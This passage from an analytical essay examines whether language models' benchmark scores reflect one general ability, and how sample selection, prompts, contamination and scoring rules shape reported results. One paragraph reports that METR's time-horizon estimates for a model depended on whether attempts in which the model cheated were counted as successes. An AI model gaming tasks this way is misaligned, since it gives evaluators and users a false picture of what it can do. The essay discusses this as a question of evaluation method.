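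Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in scores on 12 benchmarks. They also tried to group the tests by the abilities in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the theory of human intelligence behind Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, but could not get an acceptable fit. This is a reason to doubt that the human categories of ability suit language models. Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe what the models showed as general achievement, meaning what they had learned, rather than general intelligence.

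Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, repeated the analysis with newer models and harder tests, and again found a single factor. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, depended on it most. Scores depended strongly on it even in two tests of agents, one in which a model types computer commands and one in which it serves customers using software tools.

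| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | HELM tasks | 0.56 | Three related factors, the largest with 33% of the shared variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 0.73 | One general factor, 66% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 sets of puzzles | 0.64 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
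| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Not reported | One factor, 75% of all variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 0.82 | One component, 90% of all variance |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because some are shares of the total variance and others are shares of only the variance that the tests have in common. Still, every study found that models doing well on one test tend to do well on the rest.

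Krakauer has the strongest result and the smallest sample. He collected published scores for 39 models, but only 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, competition maths, programming and graduate-level science. The eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. He converts such lists into an effective dimension, which is roughly the number of unrelated tests that would spread the variance equally widely:

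$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_K)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_K^2}$$

Five unrelated tests would have eigenvalues of 1 each, and the formula would give 25/5 = 5. Five tests that agreed perfectly would have one eigenvalue of 5 and four of 0, which gives 25/25 = 1. For Krakauer's data, the sum is 5.03 and the squares add up to 20.39, so

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{5.03^2}{20.39}\approx 1.24$$

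His five benchmarks therefore distinguish between models about as well as 1.2 independent ones would. A plain count of Gato's tasks doesn't adjust for correlated scores in this way. If agents that did well on one DeepMind Lab level did well on all 254, the formula would count those levels as about one test, without anyone having to decide in advance whether they were the same task.

But the result depends on which tests and models are included. When Krakauer added a sixth benchmark, a harder test of general knowledge, only nine models had complete scores, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 62%.

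### Removing release date and size

Unlike people who take an intelligence test, language models come in successive versions, and each new version is usually better at nearly everything. A list of models from GPT-2 to GPT-5 would therefore show high correlations between almost any two tests, just as shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among pupils aged 5 to 15. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, gives this warning about its own comparison of 17 benchmarks, in which the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks on the same kind of subject and 0.68 for pairs on different subjects.

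To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. All the correlations remained positive, averaging 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The correlations therefore arise partly, but apparently not mostly, because later models are better at everything.

Size, like release date, can make some models better all round, and two models from the same month can differ a hundredfold in size. Kearns studied the effect of size using 4,395 models with public parameter counts and 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from BIG-Bench Hard, which ask a model, for example, to follow objects as people swap them or to recognise sarcasm. He used an S-shaped curve to predict each model's scores from its size, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores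 across the tests. This adjustment lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance from about 62% to 49%.

Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies mostly reflected the size of the language models. His main evidence is that a standard factor model gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance, while his own model, which accounts for size, gave two large ones with 41% and 36%. But his model also assumes an S-shaped relation between ability and score, which the standard one does not. When he made only that change, the two largest factors had 41% and 37%. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference to the split.

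Another of his experiments is better evidence that the scores have something in common besides model size. He held out each of the 19 sets of puzzles in turn and used the other 18 to estimate the models' abilities. He then used the weaker 80% of models to work out how those abilities related to scores on the held-out set, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 when he predicted from size alone, 1.47 with principal components and 1.16 with his own statistical model. A model's results on other puzzles therefore predicted its score much better than its size did, though the difference between principal components and his own model could easily be due to chance.

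Both corrections leave some differences that could make one model better than another across benchmarks. Krakauer's correction for age leaves differences in size between models of the same age, and Kearns's correction for size leaves differences in the amount and quality of training data between models of the same size. Many of the models on Kearns's leaderboard are also modified copies of a few originals and probably share their strengths and weaknesses, so the 4,395 models provide less evidence than the same number of independently trained models would. A study that controlled for date, size and training data together would probably find a weaker general factor than either study did.

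### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. He thinks developers all trained larger networks on more data at first, then began to specialise. For example, models that reason at length before answering became better at hard maths and science but improved less at other tasks.

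This is plausible, but the three groups contain only eight, seven and four models. With four models, three components always account for all the variance, so the first accounts for at least a third even if the scores are random. Krakauer says he can't confirm a second dimension statistically. When he pooled the models on these four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

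The fall from 92% to 80% also has a duller possible explanation, which is that the tests became too easy. As models crowd together near the top of a scale, the real differences between them shrink, while the random error in each score may stay about the same. If one ability lies behind two tests, the correlation between them is

$$r=\frac{S^2}{S^2+N^2}$$

where $S$ is the spread of the models' real differences in points and $N$ is the spread of the errors. With $S=15$ and $N=5$, the correlation is 0.90. If $S$ shrinks to 8, it drops to 0.72, and the first component's share on four tests falls from about 92% to 79%. I chose these spreads for illustration, so the match with Krakauer's figures is no proof, but it shows that crowding could cause a fall of this size without any specialisation.

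Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation. After he removes the first component, most correlations between the five benchmarks become negative, averaging −0.24, and he takes this to mean that some abilities trade off against each other, such as knowledge and programming. But removing a component that weights five tests about equally forces the average close to −0.25. The leftover scores have to cancel out, so a model that is above its own general level on one test must be below it on others. The few correlations that stay positive are more informative. Competition maths still correlates with graduate-level science, and school maths with programming, which suggests groups of related skills beneath the general factor.

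### Thomson's reply to Spearman

Even a strong general factor doesn't show that a general ability causes the scores. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out that test scores would also all correlate positively if the mind contained many small, unrelated abilities and each test drew on a large sample of them, because the samples would overlap.

Suppose there are 1,000 such abilities and each test score is the sum of 600 of them, picked at random. Any two tests would share about 360 abilities, so their correlation would be about 360/600, or 0.6. The first component of ten of these tests would explain 64% of the variance, close to Ilić and Gignac's result, even though the example includes no general ability.

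This fits language models rather well. Nearly every text benchmark requires a model to read a question, keep to an answer format and avoid mistakes in short chains of steps. Dhar and colleagues object to a latent intelligence because tasks overlap in what they demand, which is essentially Thomson's objection. Desai and colleagues found that a shared scoring format matters more than a shared subject, which is also what one would expect if some of the common elements have little to do with intelligence.

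Shared training data could also produce correlated benchmark scores. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web text, which contain maths, code and science in similar proportions. A developer that collects more of this text, or filters it better, gets a model that is better at all three, even if learning maths doesn't improve its programming.

An extreme case is a machine that picks a stored specialist for each task. If 50 companies each built one, and the richer companies bought more training data for every specialist, the richest company's machine would come first on every test and the poorest company's would come last. The correlations between scores on different tests would be close to 1, even though none of the machines had any general ability.

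A general factor therefore describes how systems in a group differ, and it is weak evidence about how any one of them works. Systems can also have general ability without producing a general factor. If the 50 machines were all equally good general learners, their scores would differ only by chance, so no factor would appear.

The transfer studies, which deliberately improve one skill and check whether others improve too, can separate these causes better than more correlations can. In Szot and colleagues' work with agents, training on a mixture of domains clearly helped on only one or two of five benchmarks, fewer than we would expect if the agents had a strong general ability.

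### The Epoch Capabilities Index and "Claudiness"

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the idea of a single ability to practical use. It combines 41 benchmarks into one number per model, and Epoch AI designed it to compare models that are years apart and may never have taken the same test. Epoch AI borrows the method from school exams, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, which is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The expected score is

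$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above that level should score 73%. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks connect the easy ones to the hard ones, which puts models from 2023 and 2025 on the same scale.

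This calculation assumes a single capability from the start, so the existence of the index is not evidence for one. A close fit between the index and the scores is evidence, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a very good fit. A separate principal component analysis of the same data gave a first component that has positive weights on the benchmarks listed and explains about half of the variance. That share is much lower than Krakauer's 90%, probably partly because the benchmarks are more varied and include video questions and tests in which a model operates a computer. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores based on similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

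Epoch calls the second component "Claudiness". It has positive weights on tests of agents, such as office work, operating a computer and running a factory in the game *Factorio*. It has negative weights on two vision tests and on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last. The component is a contrast that remains after general capability is removed, so GPT-5's score shows only that it was weaker on the agent tests than its overall level would predict, not that it was a bad agent.

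Epoch AI weighs two explanations for the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want all of them. Claudiness slightly favours the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on programming agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced maths. This evidence is weak, though, because the component is only borderline significant. Developers' heavy spending on practice environments for particular industries is stronger evidence for the contingent world, but they might spend the money even if such training carried over well to other work.

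The difference matters for forecasts because, in a contingent world, models can keep improving at everything only while developers keep paying for each improvement separately. Epoch suggests testing an unusual skill that developers can't have trained for and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. As with GPT-3, though, outsiders can't tell which skills are new to a model.

### A scale without a unit

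Epoch AI's capability index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI calls the scale arbitrary and fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's index value is therefore about 15% higher, but this doesn't mean that it is 15% more capable.

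A gap of 10 points multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor anywhere on the scale, so differences in points have some meaning. But this follows from the curve that Epoch chose. If we replaced each value $C$ with $e^{C/10}$ and adjusted the curve to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but GPT-5's number would be 7.4 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, reports that capabilities have risen linearly over time. On the stretched scale, the same data would show exponential growth. Such changes don't affect the ranking of models, and *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, accordingly treats the index as good only for relative comparisons.

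Placing people on the same scale as AI models is harder still. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that tries this, calls a single axis for people and AI "arguably quite objectionable" because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. No single difficulty value can describe such a benchmark, so the post also fits a version with four separate skills.

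Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, measure a question's difficulty by its content instead of by who answers it correctly. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales for the demands a question can make, such as attention, logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or above, and a rubric describes every level. A language model applies the rubrics to each question, and a system's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds about half the time. This is close to the difficulty curve of Hernández-Orallo, one of Zhou's co-authors, but with a separate curve for each kind of demand.

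ADeLe's levels keep their meaning when new models come out. A score of 3 for logical reasoning refers to a described kind of problem, while 150 on Epoch's index refers to GPT-5. The profile can also show that a benchmark tests something other than what its name suggests, for instance if supposed reasoning questions require a lot of specialist knowledge. But people wrote the rubrics and chose the 18 scales, a weakness ADeLe shares with other lists of abilities. ADeLe also doesn't settle whether there is one ability or many, because a system's levels on the 18 scales may rise and fall together.

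### The missing images and actions

Almost all of this evidence comes from text-based tests. Krakauer's five main benchmarks, Kearns's 19 sets of puzzles and the ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis contain no robot control or video games, and hardly any images. Epoch's collection is more varied, and tests of vision and computer use are prominent in its second component. This may hint that the general factor weakens as tests move away from text.

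Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a classic intelligence test, which involves completing a three-by-three grid of patterns, in both pictures and a text version made of letters and symbols. GPT-5 solved 54% of the multiple-choice items in text but only about 28% in pictures. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open-weight model, did best on the pictures with about 49%, while people average 81%. Across the ten models, scores on the picture version had a correlation of 0.09 with the average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish that there is no relation, since the result is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. But we can't assume that the general factor from text benchmarks covers visual puzzles.

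There is even less evidence for Gato-like agents. Factor analysis needs dozens of systems evaluated on the same tests, but robot models rarely share tests because they control different bodies and use different cameras. MultiNet v1.0 compared only three models. DeepMind tested Gato in three sizes, and because three points always lie in one plane, two components would account for all the differences between their scores on any number of tasks, including Gato's 604.

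## How test conditions and selection shape impressive results

Researchers rarely give robot models and game-playing agents the same tests, so much of the evidence about them comes from demonstrations, such as a video, a sample conversation or a list of completed tasks. People also publish demonstrations of language models, as well as lists of their embarrassing mistakes. How much either proves depends on details that are easy to leave out, such as how many attempts the testers made and which ones they published.

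### Samples picked by hand

DeepMind's paper on Gato presents the agent's two language skills in different ways. For captions, it prints the first three that Gato produced for each of the first ten pictures in a set Gato had not trained on. These 30 captions are enough for a reader to estimate a rough error rate. Readers can also spot some errors by comparing the captions for a single picture, since three that contradict each other, like those for the picture with the kite, can't all be right.

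For dialogue, the researchers chose which exchanges to print, so these show only that Gato could produce such replies at least once. If a system gives a good answer with probability $p$, the chance of at least one good answer in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A reader who sees only a system's good answer can't tell how often the system succeeds. A system that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of producing at least one answer worth publishing in five attempts, and a system that succeeds one time in fifty has almost the same chance, 64%, in fifty attempts.

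Gwern published a large collection of GPT-3's poems and stories, along with his selection rates. He had to read 50 to 100 poems by GPT-2 to find one worth showing, but only three to five by GPT-3. These rates are one reader's impressions, but without them, readers couldn't tell whether ten good poems were the best of 30 or of 1,000.

### The list of GPT-3's mistakes

Selection can also make a system look worse than it is. In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an MIT Technology Review article, that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of reality. They released all their tests alongside it. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists 157 short prompts, many of them the start of a story, with GPT-3's continuations and the pair's grades. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers.

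They also call these numbers "essentially meaningless", and they are right. They designed the prompts to be hard, tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably. They kept no record of how many they dropped, so the list could look the same whether they started with 200 prompts or 2,000, and it gives no failure rate for common sense in general. It does show that GPT-3 made these particular mistakes, and it includes the successes, which published examples in such disputes often leave out.

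One group of prompts works as a small experiment because only one ingredient changes. You absentmindedly pour a teaspoon of it into your cranberry juice, can't smell the drink because you have a cold, and drink it because you are thirsty. In GPT-3's most probable continuation, you ended up in hospital if the ingredient was bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant, and died if it was grape juice. Marcus and Davis graded the first three continuations as successes and the last as a failure. But the outcomes were so similar that GPT-3 may have been completing a story about poisoning each time, without using information it had learned about the ingredient. The failure therefore casts doubt on the three successes. It isn't conclusive, because being unable to smell the drink hints at danger in every version, and a person asked to finish the story might also assume the drink was poisonous.

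### Whether the prompt was to blame

Gwern argued against drawing conclusions from such failures under the heading "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". He wrote that he had often fixed a reported GPT-3 failure with a better prompt or settings. He compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose. In *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, Arram Sabeti ran four slightly different story prompts five times each and likewise concluded that a failure proves only that the prompt didn't work.

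The wording of a prompt matters because GPT-3 continues whatever kind of text it receives. Many of Marcus and Davis's prompts address the reader as "you", the preferred style for AI Dungeon, which makes GPT-3 more likely to continue them as adventure stories. A LessWrong post, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, gave GPT-3 questions that Marcus had used against GPT-2, but framed them as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them well.

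The way software picks each token also affects results. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it picks at random, favoring more probable ones. A comment on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* points out that temperature 0 can produce a wrong answer every time, even when the right answer is more probable overall. Suppose one opening has a 40% probability and leads to a wrong answer, while three others have 20% each and lead to the right one. At temperature 0, the model is always wrong. With random picks, it is right 60% of the time, and taking the most common answer from many attempts would nearly always be right.

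Gwern's rule is sound for open-ended answers, which are hard to get right by luck, but it is less safe for multiple choice. If a model is guessing on a question with four options, someone who tries ten prompts has a 94% chance of getting the right answer at least once. The rule is also incomplete, because nobody can test a claim if no number of failures counts against it.

One success in several attempts also doesn't address what most users care about. It may show someone who already knows the answer that the model has the knowledge somewhere, but someone who doesn't know the answer can't tell which attempt to believe. Marcus's main complaint was that these systems are unreliable, and finding a better prompt afterwards does little to answer it.

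### Alexander's retests and the two bets

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, retested the examples on a newer version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one grades. He gave it four and a half out of six on those that the original GPT-3 had failed. He saw a pattern in which Marcus lists some mistakes, the next model no longer makes them, and Marcus finds new ones.

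Some of Alexander's results depended on how he worded the prompt. In one, he described leaving keys at a booth in a pub and then going home, and asked where they were now. The new model answered that they were in a purse. When he reworded the prompt, it answered that the keys would be gone the next morning. When he asked directly, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. He still marked the original answer wrong, but he thought the prompt's phrasing was largely to blame.

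Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that retesting only failures can reveal improvement but never deterioration. So they reran the whole set, now 80 prompts, on the newer version. It succeeded on 40, or 50%, up from 45% in 2020. But some answers had got worse. For example, the old model correctly answered seven when asked how many frogs are on a log if there are six, two leave and three join, while the new one answered five.

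Their objection is stronger than they made it. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each item right. If someone picks six items it has just failed and runs the same model again, it will get at least four right about one time in three. This worry applies to Alexander's second test, where two of the four clear improvements concerned a dining table that won't fit through a door and lemonade stirred with a cigarette. In 2020, the original GPT-3 had failed each of these at one temperature setting and passed it at the other.

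But the rerun is also flawed, because Marcus and Davis used only temperature 0.7 in 2022, whereas in 2020 they had tested nearly every prompt at both 0 and 0.7. The table lists results by temperature for the first 21 different prompts they tested at both, all on biological or physical reasoning.

| Version and setting | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
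| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 4 | 9 |

At the same temperature, successes on these prompts rose from two to eight, a larger improvement than the overall change from 45% to 50% suggests. But the new model did worse than the old one had at temperature 0. Results differed more between the two 2020 settings than between the two models. The comparison is rough, because the 2020 runs at 0.7 also discouraged repeated words and the critics did the grading themselves. Still, someone who reported only one row could reach very different conclusions about GPT-3's common sense depending on which row they chose.

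In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he claimed that the kinds of mistake stay the same, because the models have no real understanding of the physical and social world. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of reasoning within a day. OpenAI had never let them test GPT-3 properly before its general release, and a stranger had run their 2020 prompts as a favour.

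Alexander turned down Marcus's bet in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected the testers to find many failures. He did bet with a reader called Vitor about whether image generators like DALL-E would soon stop making certain mistakes. Marcus's bet would have settled little. If a model fails on only 1% of prompts, two people who try 1,000 in a day will find about ten failures, and nobody would conclude from those that the model understands nothing.

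Alexander accepted that fixing the examples doesn't prove Marcus wrong either. Programmers could stop ELIZA, a simple chatbot, from saying hello twice in a conversation, and it would still not be intelligent. The two men differ mainly in their forecasts, which no list of errors from 2020 could settle. Alexander thought it 60% likely that AGI would require another paradigm shift and 34% likely that it would require deliberately built-in symbolic reasoning of the kind Marcus favours. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put these at 90% and 80%.

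### Performance and competence

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, which helps with disputes like this one. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction for language. A native speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim", and a listener who knows all the grammar in a long, tangled sentence can fail to understand it because they run out of memory.

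Infants who watch a puppet show stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected it to fall. When babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, that may only reflect poor control of their hands. A fairer test can also support the conclusion that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing didn't depend on his vocal tract, this failure was much better evidence that he lacked the ability than a failure to speak would have been.

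Gwern's rule is that failures can't prove an ability is absent, but the Nim case shows that they become stronger evidence as testers rule out other explanations. If a model still fails after a fair search through prompts, settings and answer formats, that is much better evidence that it lacks the ability than a failure under one odd prompt.

Some of GPT-3's reported failures reflected how it was tested rather than what it could do. OpenAI found that it did no better than chance on Word in Context, but Gwern reports that better prompts raised its score above 70%. Luck can't explain this, since on several hundred yes-or-no items, even the best of 100 useless prompts would reach only about 55%. He also reports that its arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers contained commas. Without commas, the software splits long numbers into tokens in ways that obscure the digits, so some of the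 steep decline on longer sums may reflect this splitting rather than weak arithmetic. GPT-3 also translated from French worse with the ten worked examples in Brown and colleagues' prompt than with only a label for each language, apparently because it treated the examples as a story to continue.

The distinction also applies to successes. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as a calculator and a child do when both answer 56 to seven times eight. This may be true of GPT-3's correct prediction about bleach, or of a model's correct answer to a question that was in its training data. People who use the distinction to excuse a model's failures should be as ready to question its successes, though in practice each side tends to apply it only when it supports their view.

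Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or set each a version of the task that suits it. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can call a picture anything, so a fair test could give both the same list.

The choice of which people serve as the standard also matters. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. Alexander put the questions Marcus had asked GPT to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. He asks whether that means the child has no model of the world. One child is a small sample, but very few critics had tested the questions on people at all.

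Alexander also retells an interview by the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. Asked what colour the bears there are, the man replied that he had only seen black bears and did not talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander takes this as a sign that people have to learn abstract reasoning. But the man added that he might believe an old man who had been there, so his answer could equally be a failure of performance. He may have followed the logic but refused to treat a stranger's premise as knowledge.

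### Contamination

A test item that was in the training data can produce success without the competence it is meant to show. If a share $c$ of the items leaked, and the model gets a fraction $m$ of those right and a fraction $a$ of the rest, its score is

$$cm+(1-c)a$$

If a model scores 50% on unseen items and 90% on leaked ones, and a fifth of the items leaked, its overall score is 58%. OpenAI tried to estimate GPT-3's score on unseen items by excluding test items that shared a 13-word sequence with the training data. This changed few scores by much, so word-for-word copies probably weren't responsible for most of them.

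The method can miss leaked questions and flag others that never leaked. If the training text contains only a paraphrase of a test question, the two share no long run of words, and the question stays in the "clean" set. A reading test may borrow a passage from a website, and its questions are then flagged because the passage appears in the training text, even though the questions and answers don't. The clean items may also be easier or harder than the others, which would change the score even if nothing had leaked.

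Examples in published criticism can also leak into training data. Marcus suspected that his might have entered the data of later models, but he couldn't check because companies keep those data secret. One of the prompts, about buying a boy called Jack a top, goes back to a problem from 1972. Alexander had tried a similar new question alongside each old one and saw no sign that OpenAI had added the originals. This is a sensible check for outsiders who can't see the training data, though a handful of questions can reveal only a large effect.

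SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and automatic tests check whether it works. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. It concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability usefully.

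That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI deliberately looked where models were failing, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the other 362. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty tests lower them, but the two can also interact. If a test accepts only a solution that matches some detail of the original programmer's code, a model that remembers that code passes, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could then reflect better memory of the original code.

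### What counts as a success

Testers also have to decide how to score a model that reaches the goal in a way they didn't intend. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it gave figures of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated.

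The figures are so far apart because few tasks are that long and success declines only gradually with length. If every doubling of length cuts the odds of success by a third, a model that completes 44% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. If counting cheated attempts as successes raises its success rate on those tasks to 75%, the horizon becomes about 105 hours. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so the two higher figures are much less reliable than the lowest.

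Counting a cheated attempt as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting it as a failure may understate its competence, because the model might have managed the task without the shortcut. The cleanest solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. Until someone does, the horizon depends on the scoring rule as well as the model.

In OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, scores with partial credit are not comparable to scores for full completion. An agent that does nine of the ten steps in every task but never finishes gets 90% with partial credit and 0% for full completion. One that finishes half of the tasks and gets nowhere in the others scores 50% on both measures. The gap between the measures widens as tasks get longer. If one mistake ruins a task, an agent that does each step correctly 95% of the time will complete a 20-step task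 only 36% of the time. A company that compares its own partial-credit score with a rival's full-completion score can therefore claim a large lead that doesn't exist.

### What a demonstration of breadth has to report

A reader needs to know how many attempts the testers made, how they selected the results they show, and exactly which prompts and settings they used. Reports often include only some of these details.

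| Demonstration | Attempts | Selection | Prompt | Novelty of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato's captions | Three per picture | First samples for the first pictures | Printed | Pictures kept out of training |
| Gato's dialogues | Not given | By hand | Taken from an earlier paper | Not given |
| Marcus and Davis | Usually one at each of two settings | Dropped an unknown number of prompts that AI Dungeon handled well | Printed | Mostly new, some borrowed |
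| Alexander | One, plus some rewordings | Only items that an older model had failed | Printed | Already published, with similar new items as a check |

None of these tests involved tools, but most current demonstrations do, so reports of them should also describe the software around the model. Differences in that software were enough to account for the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. If the agent could search the web, run code or ask a person for help, the result measures the whole system rather than the model alone. It also helps to know whether the developers adjusted that system after seeing the test tasks.

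To support a claim of breadth, testers also need to report how they chose the tasks, because they can select tasks as well as attempts. A developer could try an agent on 1,000 kinds of task, find 50 that it does well, and publish an unedited video of its first attempt at each. Every video would be genuine, but together they would make the agent look far more general than it is. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) discloses selection in the opposite direction. He calls his examples "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and mentions about ten correct answers that he left out. The best protection is to publish the list of tasks before the first attempt and then report the results for all of them. If that isn't possible, reporting the number of tasks tried and abandoned would at least let readers judge whether 50 successes are most of what the agent attempted or a twentieth of it.

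## Whether broad benchmark scores predict paid work

If high scores on many tasks reflect a general capability, they should also predict how well a system does on other tasks. Paid work is a good test of this because customers and employers, not benchmark designers, decide what the work is.

### ARC scores and what people prefer

Dhar and colleagues, who define generality as average performance over tasks, doubt that tests of "intelligence" predict much else. They plotted language models' scores on the first two versions of Chollet's ARC puzzles next to their ratings on LMArena, a website where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Models with higher ARC scores did not always have higher ratings. ARC scores also did not reliably predict results on three everyday tasks: answering school science questions, picking out names and similar details from text, and answering programming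 questions.

Exceptions on a plot show that ARC scores predict LMArena ratings imperfectly, but showing that they predict them poorly requires a correlation with a margin of error. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.3 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. In 2025, scores on the second version of ARC were so low that chance may explain much of the difference between models. LMArena ratings are based on people's votes, which may partly reflect an answer's style, so a weak correlation could be due to LMArena as much as to ARC.

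The plots also cover only one kind of puzzle. A broad set of benchmarks might predict paid work much better, as Dhar and colleagues' preference for breadth suggests.

### Predicting one benchmark from eleven others

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a broader set, taken from the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model on the same benchmarks with the same software. The leaderboard had enough scores in July 2026 to include 421 model configurations. Each configuration is one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort.

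Four of the twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid work. GDPval consists of professional assignments. In Terminal-Bench v2.1, a model operates a computer by typing commands, and in τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, it serves customers using software tools. The other eight mostly test knowledge, science, coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and Zhu ran both main tests on those.

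The structural test checks whether the four economic benchmarks form a group of their own. If paid work required a separate ability, models should differ along a second dimension that affects these four more than the rest. Zhu compared the eigenvalues with those from random score tables of the same size to decide how many dimensions were real. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random data rarely exceed. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu also found no second factor after removing the effect of release date, so by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, there is no separate economic factor.

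When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks depended mainly on the same one. But even this factor is not specific to paid work, because a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers also depends mainly on it, and more strongly than either customer-service test does.

Zhu tests prediction by hiding one economic benchmark and forecasting each model's score on it from its scores on the other eleven. One forecast uses only the average of those eleven scores, and another uses three factors calculated from them. Every forecast is for a model that Zhu did not use to fit the method.

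| Basis of the forecast | Share of variance it predicts |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 45.9% |
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77.1% |
| Three factors | 80.8% |

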